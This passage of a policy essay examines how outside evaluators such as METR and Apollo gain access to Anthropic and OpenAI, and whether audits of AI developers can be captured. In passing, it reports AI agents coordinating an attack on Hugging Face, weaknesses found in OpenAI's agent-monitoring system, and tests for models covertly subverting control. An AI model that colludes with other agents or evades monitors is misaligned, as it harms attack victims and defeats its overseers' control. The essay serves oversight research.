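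The signatories include the chief executive of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff, both in a personal capacity. Both organisations later signed agreements with OpenAI, so people who helped set the standard also had to decide how much less they would accept.

#### Anthropic

The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. These ties are hard to reconcile with the Forum's first condition, because a harsh report could cost Accenture far more than the evaluation fee.

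METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models' abilities and behavior, negotiated different terms. In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic later became more open. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about redactions. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

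Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment (making models do what their developers intend), except for customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

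Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The company says it will generally try to share such details, after an internal review, if an assessment requires them. METR also keeps the team's work from its other researchers, even those on other Anthropic projects.

Only METR has these terms. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can criticise. Those in the top tier also get employee-like access. Anthropic says it will consider promoting SecureBio after its current review. An evaluator whose promotion depends on the company could become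 cautious, even if nobody at Anthropic intends that.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, the day California sued. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It will also assess the systems that monitor the models.
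- **Transluce** will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check alignment late in training.
- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training and help to debug them.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months, assess four claims and publish two reports. One of the claims is that training did not reward models for subverting human control. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or a risk to its intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI also picks the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names.

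Apollo also can't publish claims based on what employees say in those conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to them or Apollo can establish them independently, according to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system stopped working for a week. Apollo can report the failure if it finds the gap in the logs. If it doesn't have access to those logs, it has to ask OpenAI to attest to the failure. OpenAI can decline, in which case Apollo can tell readers only that OpenAI declined an attestation and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

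The rule sensibly guards against publishing an engineer's mistake or a rumor. But it also gives management a say over the evidence most likely to reveal undocumented problems. The privacy assessments at Facebook had a similar weakness, because they started from what management chose to assert. Apollo is in a better position than Facebook's assessor was, because it can run its own experiments and disclose a refusal.

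METR's assessment at OpenAI is narrower than the one it wanted. METR can study only one training run, though it sets its own priorities within that run. In October it had proposed that evaluators ideally get access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the limits the article criticises come from the companies' own announcements.

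Goodfire is an assessor only in a loose sense, because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. That suggests Goodfire values its independence, but it might still sell to OpenAI one day, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms.

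#### The terms compared

The table sets the main agreements against the Forum's conditions. A dash marks a term that the accounts cited here do not give.

| Term | Forum's minimum | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI's other assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI systems, serious incidents and company practices | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims, for agreed models and periods | METR: one training run, with a monitoring review planned. Transluce: alignment tests. Goodfire: training runs |
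| Staff interviews | Candid, one-to-one talks with relevant staff | Staff may talk as to a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Staff approved by OpenAI | Transluce: pre-approved researchers |
| Redaction | Time-limited, for a few protected interests | Narrow categories set in advance; METR may criticise | Confidential material, but not for being unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect | OpenAI removes confidential information |
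| Publication | Findings and evidence | No company veto | Two reports, with the attestation rule | After redaction |
| Duration | No set length | — | Four months | METR: the first phase covers one run |
| Payment | Not tied to findings; secure after a harsh report | Anthropic was planning pilots in which nonprofits use their own money | — | — |

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to the minimum, but its arrangement with Accenture doesn't. OpenAI does best on the condition of having several evaluators, since it has four, but it falls short on access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who says only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee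 who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would deter people who want to report something awkward.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging key safety claims. That may be true of the claims OpenAI agreed to have checked, but an assessor who can read only what bears on a chosen claim is less likely to find a problem nobody thought to ask about.

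OpenAI said in its announcement that the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord but, as Mowshowitz observes, did not mention Altman's pledge. The agreements easily satisfy the accord because it requires so little, but they fall short of "employee-like access". Mowshowitz still thinks people should welcome them, because OpenAI chose credible assessors and nobody forced it to admit any.

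### Three dismissals

In October, between the pledge and the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. They later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. When the November terms appeared, he wrote that Altman's promise was "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

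OpenAI says the November agreements are the programme's first phase. That answers Korbak's complaint about the terms, but it doesn't explain why the company dismissed him. The three employees criticised OpenAI publicly only after they lost their jobs, so that criticism cannot have been the cause. OpenAI could have dismissed them for raising the same worries internally beforehand, if they did so, or for reasons unconnected with the evaluators. Neither the timing nor an employer's stated reason would settle this without personnel records or messages from the people who made the decision.

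The dismissals matter to the assessors whatever the reason for them, because an outside team needs someone inside who knows where the records are and wants the team to find them. OpenAI lost one such person a month before it announced the new programme. Other employees may also have concluded, perhaps mistakenly, that helping outsiders was risky.

### What the assessors published

METR had been reviewing developers' safety claims long before anyone offered it a place to work inside a company. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. METR assessed whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly, reasoned soundly and reached conclusions that the evidence supported. METR had seen part of the non-public evidence through other work with Anthropic, but it did not judge whether the company was right to leave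 such evidence out of the report.

In June 2026, before embedded assessment began, METR evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to a version of the model without the usual safeguards and to the model's raw reasoning, which outsiders rarely see. In exchange, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR wrote. METR (2026) disclosed this in a note at the top of its post. The note is useful, but readers can't tell from it whether OpenAI changed anything.

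#### The Hugging Face investigation

After the July attack, OpenAI let in two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems. They first had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Their August report described how agents that should have been working separately had coordinated the attack. Much of what the public knows about the incident comes from that report.

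The three investigators had six days to examine more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, or nearly 3,900 per person per day. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents and warned readers that these AI analysts have much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said afterwards that their output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The team's candour about these weaknesses makes its report more believable than Facebook's clean assessments were. But a company can still limit an investigation by allowing it little time, even if it redacts nothing.

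Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood also tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators had also agreed not to independently disclose what OpenAI redacted.

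OpenAI's terms have become less restrictive since the summer. In June, its communications and legal team had to approve a post. For the monitoring review, assessors could publish a summary but could not disclose the redactions. Under the November agreement, Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. These were different assessors doing different jobs, so the trend is tentative, but it is the opposite of the retreat that critics describe. OpenAI has moved away from Altman's promise, but its earlier practice was worse than both that promise and the current terms.

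#### The report on Anthropic

METR's first large product under the new terms at Anthropic was a November report on the pace of development there. Anthropic uses AI to build its next models faster, and Boise State Public Radio reports that recent findings on this have raised concern about how close leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI on its own. An outside team is especially valuable here because Anthropic has an interest in how fast people think it is moving, since a high figure may impress investors and a low one may reassure regulators.

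It is also where redactions do the most damage. Anthropic says some information about its computing power and training is commercially sensitive, and that malicious actors could use some of its safety information. Both reasons are plausible. But the computing figures are central to working out how far AI has accelerated a company's research, because they help separate the effect of AI from the effect of buying more chips. Reuters reports that evaluators and developers have repeatedly argued over this kind of information, which can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk.

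The agreement handles the problem by giving the evidence to METR and releasing METR's conclusions to the public. Readers then have to trust METR, though it helps that METR is allowed to say if it thinks a redaction hid something important. A second evaluator with the same access would help more, because it could check METR's reading of evidence the public can't see. Anthropic had no other evaluator in its top tier in October.

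An embedded assessor could get all the access it asked for and still miss a danger. Evaluators told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results are often a poor guide to how a model will behave in other settings. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, said evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex.

### Who wanted the limits

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised broad access, but the company's contracts gave less, so somebody inside narrowed the promise. The public record doesn't identify who. Altman may have spoken before asking what was feasible, as Korbak's word "overpromise" roughly implies, or lawyers may have cut the terms back when they drafted the contracts. Communications and legal are the only departments named, because METR disclosed their power over its June post, but that disclosure doesn't show what they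 did in November.

Safety staff are the only group whose wishes are partly known. The three former employees wanted assessors to have the access Altman described. The people who run the programme, including Ahmad, defend its terms, so the safety staff evidently did not all agree. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure a few days before the Hugging Face attack, but nothing connects the departure to outside assessment.

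Product teams and investors have clearer motives for narrowing the terms of an assessment, but neither has a recorded part in the decisions. A product team loses time if an assessor finds a fault before a release. Investors would lose money if a damaging report came out before OpenAI's stock market listing, reportedly planned for 2027 or sooner. An investigator would still need evidence that either group had asked for narrower terms.

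Developers also have a reason to limit evaluators that doesn't involve factions. They worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, and METR works inside two rivals at once. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public AI models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. This worry can justify keeping a model's design from evaluators, but it is a poor reason for choosing which employees they may talk to, since approved employees know just as many secrets as the others. Anthropic has the same secrets to protect, and it relied on excluded subjects and confidentiality agreements instead of a list of approved staff.

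OpenAI and Anthropic have little financial leverage over METR, which announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But METR can study an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access. Anthropic's terms improved in October, perhaps partly because METR was hard to replace. Few groups have its expertise, and Anthropic had just promised embedded evaluators and needed a credible one. Reuters' source says that Anthropic became more open during the talks, but doesn't say who inside the company argued for more openness.

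## Whether AI developers face the same dynamics

OpenAI's pledge of broad access had shrunk into narrower contracts before any law required the company to admit assessors. Until the Illinois audits put a legal duty to the test, one can still ask whether developers are in the same position as the insiders who captured earlier reforms. An argument that they are needs five premises:

1. A real mandate would cost a powerful faction inside the developer something it wants to keep.
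2. That faction controls what assessors see.
3. Assessors depend on developers for access, income or future work.
4. The state is unlikely to punish a developer severely.
5. Formal compliance satisfies the customers, investors, courts and legislators whose approval the developer wants.

If all five hold, one should expect partial compliance, because insiders have a reason to weaken the mandate and little to fear from doing so. In terms of the lender's model, a costly mandate raises the rent that insiders are protecting. Their control over records and assessors lowers the chance of exposure, and a reluctant state lowers the chance of punishment.

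Some developers would probably also turn the audits to their own use. *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, by Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, explains that a bill in Ohio would presume a developer had taken reasonable care if it had submitted to checks by a licensed assessor. Hadfield sat on California's expert panel, and Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private assessors. Under such a law, a developer could use a lenient audit to defend itself against claims by people its model had harmed.

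Some of the premises matter more than others. If insiders lost nothing under a real mandate, they would have no motive to weaken it, and if nobody rewarded the mere appearance of compliance, they would gain little by faking it. Control over records and influence over assessors, however, can substitute for each other, so a safeguard that removes only one of them leaves most of the argument intact. An assessor with no ties to the developer can't find problems in files she never receives, and one who has every file may still soften her report to keep the contract.

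### What a real audit would cost

The fee is trivial for a frontier developer. A finding that holds back its model while a rival releases one could hurt it much more, but a mandate can reduce that risk because it binds the rival too. Hadfield and Freedman argue that compulsory minimum standards protect a careful developer from being undercut by a careless one, so an executive who privately wants to slow down might welcome them.

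This works only if the audits are equally strict. When developers pick their own auditors, the developer with the most lenient auditor releases its model first, which gives the others a reason to switch auditors.

Some insiders would also gain from a strict audit. AVERI, a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded to promote audits of frontier AI, told Fortune (2026) that current and former employees of frontier developers had donated to it. Brundage said they "would love to see more accountability". Safety staff like these could help an outside party, as Japanese retailers helped American negotiators. But all the donors were non-executive employees, and the premise requires only that the people who would lose from an audit outrank those who want one. The premise is weakest at a company where safety staff can delay a release on their own authority.

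### Who controls what assessors see

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) wrote that the public knew about the hacking incidents of summer 2026 only because the companies had chosen to disclose them. That claim is too strong for the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI says it learned of its agents' part only after hearing from the victim. But outsiders have no similar way to learn about a failed safety test, or about an agent that escaped and did no damage, so the claim holds for much of what an auditor would want to see.

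Developers can reply that they limit access to protect their models from thieves and their trade secrets from rivals. These are good reasons for some limits, but engineers may be able to resolve part of the conflict between security and outside testing. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an AVERI pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. This protects the evaluator's secrets and stops a developer from preparing its model for those questions. If a similar arrangement let evaluators test a model without being able to copy it, a developer that still refused access would need a reason other than the risk of theft.

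No such technique exists for interviews or internal messages, but secrecy did not justify OpenAI choosing which employees assessors could meet.

### Whether assessors can do without developers

Some assessors avoid depending on developers for money. METR has raised tens of millions of dollars in commitments, and none of the funders that AVERI named to Fortune is a frontier developer.

Refusing fees does not end an evaluator's dependence on developers. Tech Policy Press reports that METR gets early access to models and computing credits from the companies it works with, while organisations without such relationships often can't get full access. Illinois gives auditors a legal right to the materials they need, but the developer still chooses the auditor. Independent funding therefore weakens the premise for income, but not for access or future work.

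### How much the state can threaten

A state has much more power over a company than a lender has over a government. The IMF can withhold its money, but it can't search or fine a finance ministry. A state can subpoena a company's records, sue it, fine it and restrict its products. A government can also refuse a loan, whereas a company has to leave the jurisdiction to avoid a law. The threat of state action is credible, since California sued OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face attack.

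The premise is more convincing as a claim about whether states will use their power. Illinois's fines are small next to a developer's revenue. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, doubt that governments could bar an AI company from a market where it is well established, noting that Microsoft still operates in the markets where it faced legal action for anti-competitive behaviour. A government may also see its developers as an advantage over foreign rivals. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, admit that their proposal for private regulators cannot create the political will to restrain developers.

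Companies can also lobby the legislature that regulates them, or ask a higher legislature to overrule it. Dean Ball, who advocates private governance for AI, described a federal standard shielding developers from most liability as the easiest thing for the industry to rally behind. His comment appears in *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California's AI rules*, an article reproduced by the California State Senate.

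A government that can punish AI companies can also favour some of them. The White House has evaluated models without saying who the evaluators were or how they reached their conclusions. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that outsiders cannot tell whether a company passed on its merits or through political connections.

### Who is satisfied with the form

Brundage told Fortune that businesses buying AI might demand audits to make sure models work as promised, and that insurers or investors might demand them too. All three could lose money on a bad model, so they have a reason to ask what an audit covered.

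Keller Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that some buyers might prefer a lenient assessor, because they would take it as a sign that the developer concentrates on features. These buyers also wouldn't bear the full cost of a catastrophe. Insurers would bear more of it, but CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that they cannot see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a way to verify their customers' defences.

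People who accept a limited audit may just be patient, since OpenAI calls its agreements a first phase and few organisations can do this work. If a pilot or a shortage of assessors explains the early limits, the terms should become less restrictive as more assessors qualify. If the number of qualified assessors has doubled by 2029 and they still need the company's approval to interview staff, the shortage doesn't explain that restriction.

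### What makes AI harder to check

AI models change faster than governments or factories. A chimney that an auditor measures in March will probably still be there in December, but a developer may replace its main model several times between yearly audits. Insiders who dislike a finding don't have to suppress it, because they can wait until nobody uses the model it describes.

Because there are few developers, each also has influence over its assessor. An auditor in Gujarat who upset one plant's managers could look for work at hundreds of other plants. If six developers buy audits and an assessor works for three of them, angering one client could cost it a third of its income. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition among private regulators is hard to sustain where only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI.

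Finally, assessors have no settled standard for what counts as safe, so a developer can dismiss an unwelcome finding as one expert's opinion. But if the standard were fixed, a developer could meet it without making its model much safer. Hadfield and Clark describe China's rules for generative AI, which require a developer to have a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. Anyone can check those figures, but Hadfield and Clark say the effect on the quality of the systems is unknown. A developer could pass by training its model on similar questions.

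### The dispute over licensed private assessors

Hadfield and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, first proposed regulatory markets in 2019. Under their plan, the government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It would then license private regulators that could show their methods achieve those outcomes. Every company would have to hire one, but could choose which and switch later. The private regulators could write rules, demand data and, if the government authorised it, impose fines.

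These regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. In theory they could not compete by being lenient, because the government would measure the results and revoke the licences of those that fell short. Hadfield and Clark want a market because they think public agencies are poorly equipped to invent new tests as fast as companies invent new AI. A profitable industry of private regulators would attract engineers and investors to the work of inventing tests.

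Freedman's organisation, Fathom, promotes a version in which developers volunteer for assessment and receive some protection from liability in return. According to Scholl, Freedman argued that independent assessors could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Writing with Hadfield, Freedman cites the private body that regulates thousands of American brokerage firms under Securities and Exchange Commission supervision. They accept that only government can set compulsory minimums, decide who is liable for harm, and grant or revoke licences. Fathom's Washington Examiner article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, compares the method to an independent crash test rather than an audit of whether a developer kept its word. An assessor who tested the model itself would depend less on the promises the developer chose to write down.

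LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that Connecticut will run a multi-year pilot in which it may approve up to five such assessors, and that their certificates will help companies in court but not shield them completely.

Scholl thinks the agencies that rated bonds before the 2008 financial crisis show how this would go wrong. Banks bundled loans together and paid the agencies to rate the bundles. If an agency refused to give the top grade, AAA, to a bundle its analysts thought didn't deserve it, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The agency would lose business immediately, whereas the penalties for a bad rating arrived years later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival. Scholl expects AI assessors to behave the same way, doing the minimum the government requires and competing on speed and price.

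Hadfield and Clark draw a different lesson from the same rating agencies. They stress that the agencies were deliberately shielded from liability for their errors and faced no formal government oversight, while Scholl stresses that the government had certified them. Both can be right, since a government can certify an agency without checking its ratings. The disagreement is therefore about whether a government would notice that an assessor had become lenient and then revoke its licence.

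There are good reasons to doubt that regulators would revoke an AI assessor's licence. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because too few would remain, and that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000. Revoking a licence would be at least as hard if only a handful of groups could assess frontier AI.

Outcomes are also hard to measure for the worst risks. A government can count car accidents but not the biological attacks that a model nearly made possible. In Hadfield and Clark's example of testing for this danger, a group of experts would judge whether an assessor's methods warrant "high confidence" that a model resists misuse. A lenient assessor might satisfy the experts for years. Credit ratings were easier to check because borrowers eventually repaid their loans or defaulted.

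Hadfield and Clark also say that a government could supervise five or ten private regulators more easily than 1,000 companies. That advantage disappears for frontier AI, which has only a few developers.

Scholl says that assigning assessors at random, a remedy proposed for the rating agencies, would destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. But it would end only the competition for clients. A government could assign the work itself and pay more to assessors whose findings held up when another team repeated them, as in Gujarat. Assessors would then have a reason to develop better tests and no reason to please the developer.

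LawAI agrees that developers shouldn't hire their own assessors, and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that misjudged a developer's safety would pay for the mistake. Another LawAI article gives the example of fire insurance, where each owner thinks mainly about one house but a company that insures the whole neighbourhood gains when fires don't spread. Insurers could not pay for a disaster larger than their capital. They would also still need assessors to look inside the developer, though they would be better clients for those assessors than the developer is.

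### How payment changes vigilance

Bova and his colleagues used game theory to study how governments should pay private regulators. In their model, each regulator first decides whether to invest in good tests. AI companies see this decision and then choose whether to develop their systems safely or cut corners, which is faster but risks a disaster. In the interesting case, companies behave safely only if their regulator is careful.

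Good tests cost a regulator 1 unit more per company than poor ones, and careless regulators never catch unsafe companies. The government has 1.2 units to spend per company. It could pay the regulator a flat fee, a bounty only when it catches an unsafe company, or what Bova and colleagues call a vigilant payment, which the regulator always receives but must return if it misses an unsafe company.

| Payment | A careful regulator earns | A careless regulator earns |
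|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant payment | 0.2 | 0 |

A flat fee rewards carelessness because both kinds of regulator get the same money. The bounty fails for a less obvious reason. Companies behave well under a careful regulator, so it catches nobody and can't recover the cost of its tests. Only the vigilant payment makes care worthwhile, since a regulator earns it by deterring violations as well as by finding them. The payment has to satisfy

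*g* > *k* / (1 − *p*²)

where *g* is the payment, *k* is the extra cost of good tests, and *p* is a careless regulator's chance of catching an unsafe company. The chance is squared because two companies compete, and a regulator keeps its payment only if it catches both when both are unsafe. If *p* is zero, any payment above 1 will do. If *p* is one half, the payment must exceed 1.33.

Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that gradually copied whoever was doing better. Under bounties, regulators stopped investing in good tests. Under vigilant payments, many regulators invested in them, but not all. Once companies behaved safely whatever the regulator did, a regulator could skip the tests and still keep its payment, and companies eventually cut corners again. Higher payments reduced this problem but also led regulators to hold back products that were worth the risk.

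The model assumes that the government can force every company to have a regulator, that companies can see how careful a regulator is before they act, and that the government finds out about every unsafe company a regulator missed. If the government found out about only three in ten, a careless regulator would keep its payment seven times out of ten, and the payment would have to exceed about 3.3 to make care the better choice.

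Bova and colleagues did not include capture in their model. With a payment of 1.2, a careful regulator is only 0.2 better off than a careless one, so a developer could buy carelessness with a promise of future work worth slightly more than that. They warn that a developer racing to be first might outbid any government. The model is also not based on data. It gives a reason to pay assessors for being right instead of for the number of faults they find, but it can't show that any payment would be enough for frontier AI.

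### Which safeguard answers which premise

The table matches the main proposals to the premise that each would defeat. Some of them are already in the California panel's plan.

| Safeguard | Premise it would defeat | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally strict audits for all developers | A real mandate is costly | Argument only | Foreign rivals may escape it |
| A right to records, systems and staff of the assessor's choosing | Insiders control what assessors see | Facebook's assessor reported weaknesses once it had to do its own testing | One company, where much else had changed |
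| Protection for whistleblowers | Insiders control what assessors see | Indirect: inside allies helped reforms in Japan and Ukraine | Neither case tested whistleblower rules |
| Assignment by the state and payment from a common fund | Assessors depend on developers | The Gujarat experiment, which cut false reports by 80 percent | The experiment tested a package, and smoke is easier to measure than safety |
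| Repeat tests, with pay for accuracy | Assessors depend on developers | Gujarat, and the model of vigilant payments | Needs tests that a second team can repeat |
| Fines tied to revenue, or power to stop a release | The state's threat is weak | Gujarat's dirtiest plants, which risked closure, made nearly all the cuts | The state may not use the power |
| Full reports published by the assessor, with a stated level of assurance | The form is enough | Ugandan schools received more of their money after the government publicised the payments | New York employers can publish a poor result without penalty |
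| Compulsory liability insurance | The state's threat is weak, and the form is enough | Experience with other kinds of insurance | Insurers can't yet see how customers control their AI |

The evidence is strongest for changing who assigns and pays the assessor. But a legislature that can pass only two of these measures should choose one that opens the records and one that makes the assessor independent, rather than two that serve the same purpose.

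### What to look for from 2028

A clean report from Illinois's first audits will say little, because a safe developer and a captured audit could both produce one. Several other observations would count in favour of capture:

- Developers remove specific promises from their safety frameworks shortly before the first audits.
- Auditors who report serious deviations lose their contracts more often than auditors who report none.
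- Limits on access fall mainly on subjects that could delay a product, even where no secret is at stake.
- A developer cites a clean audit in court or to oppose another law, and a later incident reveals that the auditor never saw the system involved.

Others would count against it:

- Reports name serious faults, the developer fixes them or delays a release, and the same auditor returns the next year.
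- A second team repeats some of the tests and gets similar results.
- Access widens as more assessors qualify.
- Developers support assignment by the state, although they would lose the power to choose.

Patterns in auditor rehiring will take years to appear. If Illinois's law covers eight developers, there will be only eight reports in 2028. If two are harsh and the auditor behind one of them loses the contract, that could easily be chance. Internal messages about why a developer replaced its auditor would be better evidence of steering than several years of rehiring data, and a court can order a company to hand them over.
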